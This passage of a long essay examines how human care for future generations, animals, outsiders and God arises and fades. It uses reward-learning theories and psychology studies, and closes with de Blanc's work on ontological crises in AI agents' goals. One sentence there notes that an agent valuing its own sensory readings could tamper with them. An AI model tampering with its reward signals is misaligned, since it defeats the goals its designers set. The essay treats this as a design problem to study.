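The exercise raised average concern by only about a third of a standard deviation. The leap in how many generations people cared about sounds more dramatic because ratings hardly change from one distant generation to the next, so a small rise everywhere moves the point where they cross a threshold by many generations. The comparison group did no exercise, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments, the imagined shards or a hint about what the researchers hoped for caused the rise. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted to the following week.

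Another result from the same research fits this route better. Participants' sense of obligation to future generations extended about twice as far as their concern for them. Law and colleagues suggest that people may still feel responsible for future generations when they no longer have personal feeling for them. This would be expected if people learn the duty as a rule, because a rule wouldn't weaken with distance unless it mentioned distance.

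Coleman and DeSteno are more doubtful about the power of argument. Their participants felt less distress about future pain than present pain, even though they already accepted that future pain is just as bad. Both findings can be right if arguments change what people say they owe future generations but have little effect on their distress.

Care of this kind is about a category, "people, whenever they live", or about the principle itself. Anything that weakens the principle would remove the care. Someone might leave the community that taught them the principle, or meet an argument against it. One such argument is Parfit's non-identity problem. A person who was taught only that it is wrong to harm people may conclude that wasting the planet's resources harms nobody, because the people born afterwards would not otherwise have existed.

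### Imagined gratitude and blame

Byrnes offers another explanation, Approval Reward. It comes from the same proposed circuit that turns a friend's pleasure into reward, when the friend is pleased with you or with something you have done.

In the forester's case, it would begin when a neighbour she admires walks through her young oaks and is delighted. Her brain registers his pleasure while his attention is on her and her work, and the circuit produces reward, which is larger because his opinion matters to her. If he were disgusted, the reward would be negative. Later she can get a fainter version of the same reward by picturing him admiring the trees, because the predictors respond to thoughts. Picturing this is quick and easy, so she does it often. Byrnes would not be surprised if an ordinary person did something like it 10,000 times a day.

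The habit changes how she sees herself. She now feels good when she thinks of herself planting trees, a feeling Byrnes identifies with pride. She comes to see planting as what she really wants, and staying in bed on a wet Saturday as a weakness. She might have thought the reverse if she had kept different company.

This can explain care for the unborn only if the admirer she pictures can be someone who does not exist yet, such as a carpenter in 2175 who thinks well of whoever grew the wood. Byrnes's own examples are about friends, idols and fashions, so this extends his theory. The extension seems natural, since a circuit that responds whether or not the son's father is still alive would probably also respond to a carpenter who has not been born.

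In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), Zaval, Markowitz and Weber asked 312 Americans to consider giving part of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity. Half of them first wrote a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The essay writers pledged $3.34 on average, and the others pledged $2.31. The participants were anonymous, so no future person could ever thank them for their pledges. If the wish to be remembered well raised the pledges, it did so without any prospect of being fulfilled. Approval Reward should work this way, because the imagined approval is itself rewarding.

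But the evidence that a stronger wish to leave a legacy explained the larger pledges is weaker than the evidence that the pledges differed. When Zaval and colleagues tested this explanation, the result fell short of significance on one standard test (p = 0.13). The comparison group wrote no essay, so six minutes of writing about doing good may have put the other group in a generous mood. People also pledged money from a lottery prize they might not win. If there was one winner, as in the pilot study, a pledge of 3.34 dollars cost the person about one cent on average.

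Thoughts of death may strengthen the same motive. *It's Only a Matter of Time* reports that people usually allocate less to others who are further in the future, but that reminding them of death reversed this pattern. The researchers attribute the reversal to a wish to have a lasting impact. Attempts to replicate other effects of death reminders have often failed, so this finding needs to be replicated before it can support strong conclusions.

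On this account, the forester wants to be well thought of. Suppose she could choose between a poor wood that will bear her name and a fine one that everybody will credit to someone else. She should prefer the first if she wants approval, and the second if she wants the carpenters to have good timber. Her care would also disappear if the people she admires began to find it silly. Secrecy would weaken it more slowly. Byrnes thinks that people feel some pull to follow a norm even when they are sure nobody will find out, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may still be nervous. He also expects that some people will break the norm once they are confident of getting away with it.

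People may get little approval for caring about future generations. Law and Syropoulos (2026) write that most Americans, whatever their politics, say they care about people living centuries from now but seldom mention it in conversation, which may lead people to underestimate how much others care. Law and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated someone who helps many people in the far future as less moral, less trustworthy and a worse friend than someone who helps fewer people nearby. Approval Reward would then discourage concern for the distant future in most groups and encourage it mainly in those that already admire it.

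### Things that need successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in lectures at Oxford in 2015 and a later book, starts from things people already value. He thinks valuing something involves attachment, and attachment requires acquaintance. Nobody can be acquainted with a person who doesn't exist yet, so the forester cannot value the carpenter of 2175 the way she values her sister. She can value oak woods, carpentry and humanity, which all need future people to carry them on.

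Scheffler distinguishes four kinds of reason for caring about future generations. Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity, which makes its end a terrible prospect. Reasons of interest arise because people's own lives go better if others will follow them. The forester's weekends would lose their point if she learned that everyone would be dead in 50 years. Reasons of value arise because valuing a thing partly means wanting it to last, and a song or a language lasts only while there are people to sing or speak it. Reasons of reciprocity arise because future people need us to leave them a habitable world, and we need them to carry on much of what we do.

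All four depend on what Scheffler calls a conservative disposition, meaning a wish to preserve particular valued things, not a political outlook. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought it reasonable to regret the loss of a valuable thing even when something slightly better replaces it. Children who want their own blanket back from the copying machine seem to have the same disposition.

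This route fits a theory of learning by reward better than one might expect. The forester has enjoyed decades of mornings among trees, which explains how she came to value woods. From her world model, she knows that a wood planted now will need keepers in 150 years. Shard theorists could say that her learned value for woods steers her plans towards people who have never rewarded anyone, even if the thought of those people brings no reward of its own.

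There is also some evidence that people care less about those they have no acquaintance with. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, a preprint covering 15 studies, reports that people give future generations less moral concern than present-day outgroups, animals and plants. This held even among people who usually care a great deal about the future. People can see and touch plants, but they also know that plants exist, whereas the existence of people in 2175 is uncertain. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether acquaintance or certainty makes the difference.

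Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who reviewed the book, objected most to the reasons of interest. If they are reasons of self-interest, she finds it somewhat grotesque to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of future people is also at stake. Her objection is about what ought to move people, and Scheffler also offers his reasons as a justification. But to explain how people come to care, it is enough that these reasons do move them, and even an unworthy motive can lead people to do a great deal for future generations.

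Greaves's objection does help show what this kind of care is about. The forester is attached to the wood, and future people matter to her partly because they will look after it. Suppose she learned that by 2175 people will have cleared the oaks for something they like much better, and will be happier for it. She should be glad if she cares about their welfare, but if she cares about the wood and the people who tend it, she will be sorry, and she may feel she has less reason to spend her Saturdays on people who will not want what she is leaving them.

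## How concern for animals and outsiders grows and shrinks

A forester shoots several deer every winter because they eat young oaks. She believes deer feel pain, and each autumn she practises on a paper target so that she can kill each deer with one bullet. Her grandfather, who looked after the same wood before her, caught deer in wire snares and saw nothing wrong with it.

A moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare a person or society considers important. The deer are near the edge of the forester's moral circle, but they were outside her grandfather's. Her values may differ from his, or she may share his values and know something about deer that he didn't. These two explanations are easy to confuse.

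### Measuring the circle

Older questionnaires had people circle the beings that counted morally and cross out the rest. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) replaced this with four levels of concern, much like the scale on which people rated future generations. Participants place 30 entities, three from each of ten groups that range from family and friends to plants and villains. An entity in the inner ring scores 3, which means that the participant feels personally obliged to protect its welfare. The outer ring scores 2, the fringes score 1, and anything beyond them scores 0, which means that concern for it would be "extreme or nonsensical". The total can run from 0 to 90.

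In the first study, 117 Americans had an average total of 44. Family and friends ranked highest, followed by the participants' own groups, people they revered, stigmatised people and outsiders. The most sentient animals ranked highest among the non-human groups, and villains ranked last, below plants. In later studies, people with higher totals volunteered more and were more likely to say they would give up their lives for others, even after Crimston and colleagues controlled for other measures of moral concern.

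People with very different patterns of concern can get the same total. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner ring and the other 15 outside scores 45, and so does someone who puts 15 in the outer ring and 15 on the fringes. But the first person has the strongest concern for half the list and none for the rest. The scale also can't record that the forester both shoots deer and tries not to cause them pain.

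Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, gave the scale to 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 46, and country explained only about 4 per cent of the differences between people's scores. If people get their values mostly from the culture around them, as Millidge thinks, one might expect countries to differ more. But students in different countries may resemble each other more than they resemble their own grandparents, and two countries can have the same average score while caring most about different beings.

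Within countries, people who trusted others more had slightly wider moral circles, and people who thought the gap between rich and poor was large had slightly narrower ones. Official inequality figures had no detectable link to the width of people's circles. Kirkland and colleagues point out that caring about many others could also make it easier to trust them.

### Whether the circle has grown

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that moral concern has spread over history from the family to the tribe, the nation, all of humanity and finally animals. He attributed much of this spread to reasoning, because people who have to justify themselves to others with impartial reasons find it hard to explain why those reasons should apply only to their own group.

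Kirkland and colleagues support this picture with estimates that violent deaths fell about fivefold when people took up farming, and a further 10- to 50-fold in Europe between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century. These figures are weaker evidence about care than they look, because people also kill less when courts and police make killing risky. Crimston and colleagues begin with legal rights. In 2008 Spain took steps towards giving great apes some of these rights. In 2012 New Zealand's government agreed to recognise the Whanganui River as a legal person, and a 2017 law did so.

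Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, replies that this history includes the beings people began to care about and omits those they stopped caring about. His main example is the gods, who in ancient Greece owned temples, treasure and slaves. Oracles took part in affairs of state. If a messenger reported that he had met the god Pan on the road and that Pan felt neglected, the assembly would listen respectfully and make amends. Modern societies give almost no weight to what such beings want. Gwern also cites ancestors, whose graves people now neglect. The son who keeps up his father's roses would have seemed less unusual in a society where everyone brought offerings to the dead.

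Animals have also lost as well as gained. Snakes were once among the most common sacred animals, and Gwern doubts that they are better off as ordinary animals inside a wider circle of moral concern. He asks what would happen to India's cows if India gave up Hinduism. Medieval courts put rats and insects on trial and sometimes acquitted them, while modern farms raise animals by the million in sheds. Even the Whanganui River's new legal status fits his argument, because it partly restored recognition that colonial law had denied. The Māori of the region had long regarded the river as a living ancestor.

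Gwern shows that the circle of moral concern has lost some members while gaining others, and that anyone who counts only the additions will always see progress. He doesn't show that the circle hasn't grown on balance, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure concern for rivers, cows and the god Pan on one scale. His case also depends on whether we narrow the circle when we stop caring about a being that may never have existed.

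### New beliefs and new values

C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, discussed a man who thought that morality must have changed because the English no longer execute witches. Lewis answered that the English no longer believe in witches. If they thought that some of their neighbours were using the devil's powers to kill people, they would want them punished. He compared this with a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice in the house, whom nobody would call humane. Most people who stopped sacrificing to Zeus likewise didn't decide that his wishes were unimportant. They stopped thinking that he had any. (Losing belief in a God one has loved is a harder case.)

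Biologists still disagree about whether fish feel pain. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues reported that trout have nerve cells that respond to damage, and that trout with acid injected into their lips rocked from side to side and took longer to start eating again. Other biologists, such as Brian Key, argue that fish lack the brain structures that pain requires. An angler could easily change their opinion about this after a few days of reading.

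Suppose an angler's concern for a hooked fish is the chance that it feels pain multiplied by how much its pain would matter to the angler. Karin has always thought that pain matters fully, whoever feels it, so she gives it a weight of 1. She used to put the chance that fish feel pain at 10 per cent, but after reading about the trout she puts it at 60 per cent. Olle has always put the chance at 60 per cent, but he used to give a fish's pain a weight of only one sixth. After an upsetting afternoon with a badly hooked perch, he now gives it a weight of 1.

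| Angler | Chance that fish feel pain | Weight of a fish's pain | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karin, before | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Karin, after | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Olle, before | 60% | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Olle, after | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |

Both sell their rods, and both would move fish inward by the same distance on Crimston's scale, but only Olle's values have changed. Karin would always have said that it is wrong to hurt fish needlessly if they can feel it, and she has now learned that they can. Olle's answer to the same question would have changed that afternoon. In reinforcement learning terms, Karin has updated her world model, while Olle has attached a different value to something already in his.

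Some of Gwern's cases look more like the reverse of Olle's. Icelanders sometimes object to a building project because they say elves live on the site, but the building goes ahead. In the Acts of the Apostles, Ananias sells some land, secretly keeps part of the money from the church, and drops dead when Peter confronts him. Christians who accept the story as true keep most of their money without fearing the same fate. Either they believe it less firmly than they say, or it matters less to them than it did to the first readers. Gwern thinks most believers don't act as if their beliefs were facts.

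Behaviour can also improve while beliefs and values stay the same. The United States hasn't executed anyone for treason in decades, and Gwern suspects this is because no traitor could now get the country invaded. He expects the executions to return if the country comes under real threat. Much kindness to outsiders may likewise last only while it requires little sacrifice.

### Meat and the minds of animals

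Karin's change of mind was simple because she had no reason to prefer one answer about trout. Now suppose she inherits a fishing boat and, over the next year, finds the sceptical biologists more and more convincing. She would still say it is wrong to hurt a creature that can feel pain. By the definition above, her values haven't changed, but her wish to go fishing has produced the belief that lets her do it.

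In 2012, Brock Bastian and colleagues found that meat eaters credited animals with less mental ability if they thought of them as suitable to eat. This alone proves little, since people may prefer to eat animals that really do have simpler minds. In a second study, the researchers reminded some meat eaters that an animal would be slaughtered for food, and these participants rated its mental abilities lower than the others did.

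The third study tested the motive most directly. Participants who expected to eat meat rather than fruit in the next few minutes lowered their estimate of the mind of the animal it came from. Those who lowered it more also felt less bad. They learned nothing in those minutes about what cattle or sheep can feel, so their belief must have changed because of the meal. It is hard to know how long such a shift lasts, and participants may have given lower ratings partly to justify themselves to the experimenter.

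The result is good evidence that the participants cared. A person who gave no weight to a sheep's suffering could eat lamb while admitting that sheep have rich inner lives. But this kind of care can last a lifetime without protecting any sheep, because people can stop believing that sheep have rich inner lives instead of giving up lamb.

Many people become vegetarian because they care about animals. In 2014 Faunalytics, an American organisation that does research for animal advocates, surveyed more than 11,000 adults. About 2 per cent were vegetarian or vegan and about 10 per cent had been in the past, so roughly five out of six people who had taken up the diet had dropped it. About a third of them did so within three months, and just over half within a year.

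This doesn't mean that a vegetarian has five chances in six of going back to meat, though advocates often repeat it as if it did. If 100 people gave up the diet within a month and 20 others kept to it until they died, five in six would have lapsed, but nobody who got past the first month would have. The survey also questioned people only once, so it relied on their memories of what they ate years earlier and counted current vegetarians as successes although some of them will stop.

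It is even weaker evidence about how much people care. Health was the only reason for starting that a majority of the former vegetarians gave, and giving up a diet adopted to lower cholesterol doesn't mean someone has stopped caring about pigs. More than a third said they would like to try again. To measure drift in values, researchers would have to ask the same people every few years how much an animal's suffering matters to them, as well as what they eat.

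### Five ways sympathy fails

Byrnes's account of sympathy explains why such care so often has no effect. *Social drives 1* lists five ways the circuit he proposes can miss someone who is suffering. Most of the examples below are invented.

| What goes wrong | With an animal | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is thinking about the sufferer | A shopper buys sausages without picturing a pig | A commuter turns the page on a famine |
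| The sufferer doesn't register as someone | A cook sees a lobster as a kind of machine | A visitor notices a patient's deformity and not his face |
| The sufferer counts as an enemy | A farmer is pleased to find the fox dead | A football fan enjoys a rival's tears |
| The sufferer seems unimportant | A driver hits a pigeon and has forgotten it by the next junction | A manager hears that the cleaner is ill and asks about the bins |
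| The sufferer seems to be doing well | An owner takes a bulldog's struggle for breath as a contented snuffle | A master is sure that his servants are happy |

Only some of these cases involve values. The master has a false belief, and the shopper may have good beliefs and values that aren't active in the supermarket. The farmer and the manager are closest to drift in Olle's sense, because they know that someone suffers and either give the suffering little weight or count it as good.

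Byrnes thinks that sympathy itself encourages these failures. Suppose a woman walks past a man sleeping in a doorway every morning, and seeing him gives her a reward of −1. She could relieve the feeling by buying him a coffee, at a penalty of 0.3, or by crossing the road and thinking about her first meeting, at a penalty of 0.05. If she learns from these rewards, she will cross the road, and after a few weeks she may not notice that she does. Stronger sympathy wouldn't help. If seeing him gave her −5, she would be keener to escape the feeling, but crossing the road would still carry the smaller penalty.

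On Byrnes's account, nobody gets rid of the fear of a spider by shutting their eyes. The woman likewise has to stop thinking about the man, not just stop looking at him. This is easier than forgetting a spider, because fear holds a person's attention, while most people can forget a stranger's misery by the time they reach the office. If she can't, the other failures can have the same effect. She can decide that he is probably drunk, or dangerous, or that he likes living outdoors.

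Byrnes asks why people keep looking at someone who is suffering. He suggests that they enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate, that anxiety can hold their attention on a sufferer even when they would rather look away, and that love and a liking for company draw them towards friends in trouble. In the example, she would buy the coffee only if the pleasure of being someone who stops were worth a little more than 0.25, so her care for the man would depend on a motive that isn't about him.

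The desire for approval can also discourage people from helping. Byrnes discusses what a blogger called the Copenhagen interpretation of ethics, in which people blame anyone who gets involved with a problem without completely solving it, but ignore those who never went near it. He thinks people learn early to judge how much others sympathise by watching how they behave with someone who is suffering. If a woman gives a suffering man a coffee and hurries to work, she shows that she can see him and still leave, while a woman who stays on the far pavement shows nothing about how much she sympathises. The woman who helped may get the worse reputation, which gives people another reason to cross the road to avoid him.

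### Outsiders as less than human

In psychology, dehumanization means seeing or treating people as less than fully human. Its most blatant form often compares them to animals, which would do much less damage in a society that treated those animals well. *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations* (Hodson and Dhont, 2023) argues that research on dehumanization needs to look at how people relate to animals.

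The best-known measure of dehumanization shows participants the "Ascent of Man", a row of silhouettes from a four-legged ancestor to an upright human, and asks how evolved a group is. Critics suspect that people who rate their enemies low on it are just expressing hatred. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pooling 88 papers and data sets covering 128,022 people. Support for violence against a group correlated at 0.35 with dehumanizing the group and 0.16 with disliking it, and dehumanization and dislike correlated at 0.40 with each other. If dislike were linked to support for violence only through dehumanization, the correlation between the two would be about 0.35 × 0.40, or 0.14, which is close to the 0.16 found.

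Most of the pooled studies measured dislike as cold feelings, a weak measure of hatred, and almost all came from the United States, Britain and Germany. Landry and colleagues therefore surveyed 3,773 people in the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, the Palestinian diaspora and India, and measured anger, disgust, contempt and hatred as well. Dehumanization still predicted support for extreme violence in all seven samples, most strongly among Ukrainians and Americans and least among Indian Hindus. The researchers also asked 1,180 people who had rated a group low on the scale whether they meant it. Fifty-nine per cent said they believed, in some sense, that the group was less than human, and the others said the rating expressed something else.

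In an experiment with 753 Americans, researchers used an intervention that had already reduced dehumanization, and concluded that dehumanization can promote support for violence. They measured both attitudes at the same time, so it is uncertain which changed first. All these studies also measured what people say they support, which may differ from what they would do.

Feelings may also influence beliefs. Giner-Sorolla (2023) reports that hostile emotions can promote dehumanization, much as people thought less of an animal's mind when a meal was approaching. Jeffry Simpson and a co-author reviewed 96 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found, according to the University of Minnesota's *Jeffry Simpson on the Perpetration of Dehumanization*, that people commonly dehumanize outsiders whatever the context. People who want some groups to dominate others do it more, and relationships and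 empathy between groups reduce it. Byrnes would expect all of this, since someone who benefits from another group's low position has a reason not to feel its distress, and friendships make that distress harder to ignore. But almost any theory would predict that friendship reduces dehumanization.

### Cruelty that sees a person

Several philosophers and psychologists doubt that cruelty has much to do with failing to see its victims as human. Tarasenko-Struc's *Humanism* sets out their argument, whose most influential version is the philosopher Kate Manne's, and then tries to answer it. Manne's main example is the man who carried out the 2014 Isla Vista killings in California. He wrote that he wanted revenge on women for refusing him sex and love. People resent only those they think have a mind and make choices, so on Manne's reading he hated these women as human beings who had used their freedom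 in ways he couldn't bear. Paul Bloom adds that the pleasure of treating people like vermin lies in knowing that they are not vermin. Harriet Over notes that propaganda calls its targets criminals and usurpers, words that apply only to people.

Tarasenko-Struc replies that a person can see the same individual in two ways. Parents sometimes see a grown daughter as both an adult and a child, and a surgeon can see the body on the table as a collection of organs while knowing that it is a patient. The killer in Manne's example also wrote that women were beasts who couldn't reason. Tarasenko-Struc concludes that the objection doesn't rule out dehumanization, though he doesn't claim that dehumanization explains most cruelty. In *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, Phillips offers another way for both sides to be partly right. Someone may accept that an enemy is biologically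 human but deny that he is truly human, in the sense of being deeply committed to good values.

Byrnes's list explains much of this dispute, because the two sides describe different failures of sympathy. A torturer who enjoys his victim's pain has to recognize that somebody is in pain. In Byrnes's terms, the part of the circuit that responds to other people is on, but its friend-or-enemy setting has switched to enemy. An official who signs a deportation order between phone calls may never think of the deportees as people. The victims may be treated equally badly in both cases, but the remedies differ. Photographs of the deportees' faces might trouble the official, but a photograph of his victim probably wouldn't trouble the torturer, who has already seen the victim's face.

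The results of five experiments by Tage Rai and colleagues fit this division. Dehumanizing someone made participants more willing to support harming them for gain, but not as a punishment they deserved. Landry's surveys fit it less well. Moral anger was presumably high in Ukraine in 2023 and in Israel a month after the Hamas attacks, yet dehumanization still predicted support for violence in both places. Perhaps people who think an enemy can't change also think that only killing will work, in which case both failures would contribute to their support for violence.

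### Which care should fade

If people came to care about others only through reward, they should care most about those whose happiness has most often coincided with their own. The rings of concern mostly fit this pattern, with family in the middle and strangers further out. But reward alone can't easily explain why people put the environment above the simpler animals, since a mountain has no happiness to coincide with theirs. People may love mountains because they enjoy walking there, or they may have learned a principle.

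The small link between trust and wide circles of concern also fits. People whose dealings with strangers have gone well have more often gained when a stranger gained, like the participants who earned money when a cartoon character was happy. People who see a wide gap between rich and poor may feel that others gain at their expense, which resembles the reversed pairing that made participants less sympathetic. However, this is one interpretation of a correlation that amounts to about one point on a 90-point scale.

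Extinction and avoidance predict different reactions to farm animals. If the shopper's concern for pigs has faded because it never brought her any reward, she should feel little when she finally sees a distressed pig. If Byrnes is right, the circuit still works and she has only stopped thinking about pigs, so the sight should upset her about as much as it would have twenty years earlier. Bastian's results favour avoidance, since people with no concern left would have little need to revise their opinion of a sheep before a meal. But participants in these studies were reacting to a reminder, and repeated exposure might extinguish concern where avoidance does not. Someone who has worked on a slaughter line for years can't look away, and may have stopped feeling concern.

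Approval should make people's care last longest when those around them share it. Faunalytics found that former vegetarians were more likely than current ones to dislike how their diet made them stand out. This fits, although former vegetarians might remember it that way because they want a respectable reason for having quit. The finding would also fit Millidge's view that people hold the values their companions talk about.

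The forester has been shooting deer for thirty winters. If she still flinches, she may do target practice partly to shorten a death she finds hard to watch. Or she may feel nothing by now and still practise because she decided long ago that an animal shouldn't suffer for the sake of a tree. In that case, the reward that taught her to care may no longer matter, and she spares the deer suffering because she follows a rule.

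## Losing belief in God

Ingrid, a nurse in a small Danish town, prays most evenings. On Thursdays she cooks soup for homeless people in the church hall, and on Sundays she doesn't shop because she thinks God would prefer her to rest. She loves God and would be ashamed to disappoint him, although she has never seen or heard him.

The man whose friend moved abroad had spent years in her company, but Ingrid has never seen or heard God, so she can know him only through her world model. *Cognitive and neural foundations of religious belief* distinguishes two sources of such knowledge. Doctrine is made up of ideas about supernatural beings that believers accept as real without having verified them in their own lives, and they learn it mostly through language and culture. Event knowledge comes from personal experiences such as praying. Ingrid learned in Sunday school that God forgives people, and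 she knows from thousands of evenings that she feels calmer after telling him what she did wrong. Millidge would probably emphasise what she learned in Sunday school, while a shard theorist would probably emphasise her experience of those evenings.

At forty, Ingrid stops believing in God. This resembles the devaluation test that psychologists gave to rats. If nobody is there to be pleased, God's approval is worth nothing, and something else must be motivating whatever she keeps doing.

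### Praying to someone

Schjoedt, Stødkilde-Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Highly religious participants recruit areas of social cognition in personal prayer*, scanned the brains of devout Danish Christians. *The convergent neuroscience of Christian prayer and attachment relationships*, a systematic review, lists 20 people, 14 of them women. The participants recited the Lord's Prayer, prayed in their own words, recited a nursery rhyme and made wishes to Santa Claus. The Lord's Prayer and the rhyme are memorized texts, while personal prayers and wishes to Santa are improvised and addressed to someone out of sight.

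Personal prayer produced more activity than either wishes to Santa or the Lord's Prayer in several brain areas that typically respond when people think about others' thoughts and feelings, including the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the temporo-parietal junction, above and behind the ear. The researchers detected no difference in brain activity between the Lord's Prayer and the nursery rhyme.

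The comparison with Santa is the most useful part of the design. Participants could picture Santa but didn't believe in him, so the difference suggests that engaging these areas takes belief, not just a vivid character. But the participants had also practised prayer for years and presumably prayed about more serious things than presents. The same areas also respond when people remember their past or reflect on themselves, which they often do in prayer.

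The pattern may not extend to every kind of prayer. *Monitoring the neural activity associated with praying in Sahaja Yoga meditation* found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex fell when practitioners prayed and rose when they improvised secular speech. These practitioners pray to reach mental silence, while Ingrid's prayers are more like a conversation.

We would expect the Danish results if a believer's idea of God can activate the circuit that Byrnes proposes, although the scans can't identify such a circuit. If people respond weakly to Santa because they don't think he exists, Ingrid may stop finding it rewarding to picture God's pleasure once she no longer thinks God exists. The son who prunes his father's roses is in a different position because he knows his father was once alive and could be pleased.

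Researchers have also studied whether prayer is rewarding. *Neural correlates of religious behavior related to Christianity*, a meta-analysis, describes a study that used the same four tasks. Both kinds of prayer raised activity in the caudate, part of the brain's reward system, while the rhyme and the wishes lowered it. The caudate also takes part in language, memory and movement, so this result is weak evidence that prayer feels good.

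Ferguson, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward, salience, and attentional networks are activated by religious experience*, found a response in the nucleus accumbens, the area that O'Connor studied in grief. They scanned 19 young Mormons who had each served as a missionary for one and a half to two years. Mormons learn to recognise an experience they call "feeling the Spirit", which the participants described as peace and physical warmth. In the scanner, participants read scripture and short Christian quotations, and after each one they rated how strongly they felt the Spirit. The quotations all came from C. S. Lewis, but the researchers attributed them at random to Mormon leaders or to outsiders such as Pope Francis, partly in case participants felt obliged to respond to their own leaders.

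The nucleus accumbens was more active during passages that participants rated highly for feeling the Spirit, but its activity was not linked to how meaningful they rated a passage. Participants also pressed a button at moments of peak feeling during church videos. The blood-flow signal rose two to four seconds after each press. Because blood flow lags behind brain activity by five or six seconds, Ferguson and colleagues infer that the activity came one to three seconds before the press.

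Ferguson and colleagues suggest that believers may come to find doctrine rewarding in itself because it goes together with spiritual feelings, which would make religious ideas conditioned reinforcers. The experiment did not test this, since nobody learned a new association. All the participants were already devout, and the researchers had picked them from 44 volunteers partly because they reported spiritual feelings in daily life. There was no comparison group of unbelievers. Ferguson and colleagues also accept that some participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted, and that the brain activity may have come after participants decided that the Spirit was present. Even without these problems, the result would be about a feeling in the believer, and someone can long for that feeling without caring much about God.

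*The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief* reports more activity in the ventral striatum when people judged religious statements than when they judged others. But activity also rose in the anterior insula, which researchers associate with pain and disgust, so religious statements may simply provoke stronger emotions. *The neural basis of religious cognition* notes that imaging results tend to be correlational, and contrasts them with studies of brain damage, which come closer to showing whether a region is necessary.

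### When the goal's object leaves the model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied the general problem behind Ingrid's situation for the Singularity Institute, which later became Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent has a model of the world, which he calls an ontology, and its goal assigns a value to each state in that model. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may not apply to any of the states it now believes in. He calls this an ontological crisis. His example is a machine that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as clearly defined objects, and it has no obvious way to work out what it should want.

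An agent that cares only about its own sensory readings avoids the crisis, because the readings stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent could tamper with the readings, which is much the same reason Yudkowsky gives.

He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state in the new model, the agent looks for the old states that correspond to it, and expresses the match as probabilities. The value of a new state s is then an average over the old states t:

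new value of s = sum over t of (probability that s corresponds to t) × (old value of t)

The agent finds the probabilities by comparing how the two models behave. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that prediction back. The translated prediction should match the one the new model gives directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. Both models should also predict the same sensations. A program adjusts the two translations in small steps to reduce the total mismatch, which de Blanc calculates using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

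He tries this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The table below shows the best translation from ten runs of the program, rounded. The last column adds a case that de Blanc doesn't discuss, in which the agent wanted to stand on the third of the four squares.

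| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still walks to the right end. The agent that wanted the third square now walks to the fourth, one step from the right end, and values the new middle square half as much. The translation is sensible, but someone who had wanted the third square because it was the third would disagree with it. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

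### Refinement and removal

The corridor only became longer, and much of what people learn about the things they love is like this. In Turner's example, a person learns that dogs are made of atoms and goes on caring about their dog. They can do so because the dog is still in the new model, as a pattern of atoms that barks, limps and gets hungry. Some theorists of idealised agents observe that everything people value seems to exist only in such high-level descriptions. A revolution in physics therefore doesn't change people's values, because people never defined them in terms of particles. These theorists would also like to know what happens when the high-level description itself changes radically.

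Ingrid's loss of faith is a change of that sort. She now thinks that nothing fits the description of God, not that he consists of something surprising, and nothing in her new model corresponds to him. De Blanc's method can be applied to her case with two small models.

In her old model, an evening ends in one of two states, "God is pleased", worth 1, or "God is not pleased", worth 0. He is pleased if she prays and not pleased if she goes straight to sleep. Her bedroom looks the same either way. The new model has a single state, "an evening at home", which follows whatever she does. The method has to express this state as a mixture of the two old ones, with a share p for "God is pleased". The mismatch is −2 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is one half. An evening is therefore worth 0.5 whether or not she prays, so she no longer has a reason to pray.

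The method works better for her soup. In the old model, either the people in the hall are fed and God is pleased, worth 1, or they are hungry and God is not pleased, worth 0. In the new model, they are either fed or hungry. The two models have the same structure, so the method matches them state for state, and feeding people keeps its full value of 1.

It would keep that value even if Ingrid had never cared about the people in the hall and had cooked only for God's sake. The method matches states by how they behave and has no information about which part of a state she valued. Keeping the value would mistranslate what mattered to a believer who loved God and only tolerated the hungry, though the hungry would benefit.

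Other proposals have the same gap. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposes that designers describe what a machine should value, so that the machine can look for matching objects in the model it learns. A description of God would match nothing in Ingrid's model. In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai suggests that people mostly avoid the problem. They keep their old picture of the world and their old values, and consult physics only when they need it, so they never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. A former believer might do something similar, and go on feeling that some places are holy or that an accident was meant to happen, while denying both if asked.

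Scientists rarely conclude that something many people love does not exist. In the discussion of *The pointer resolution problem*, a reader argues that major shifts in scientific thinking have become less frequent over the past century, so present concepts probably fit a large part of the world fairly well. Another replies that nobody can measure the fit directly. In religion, however, people lose belief in something they love often enough for researchers to study it.

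### Leaving a religion and losing a God

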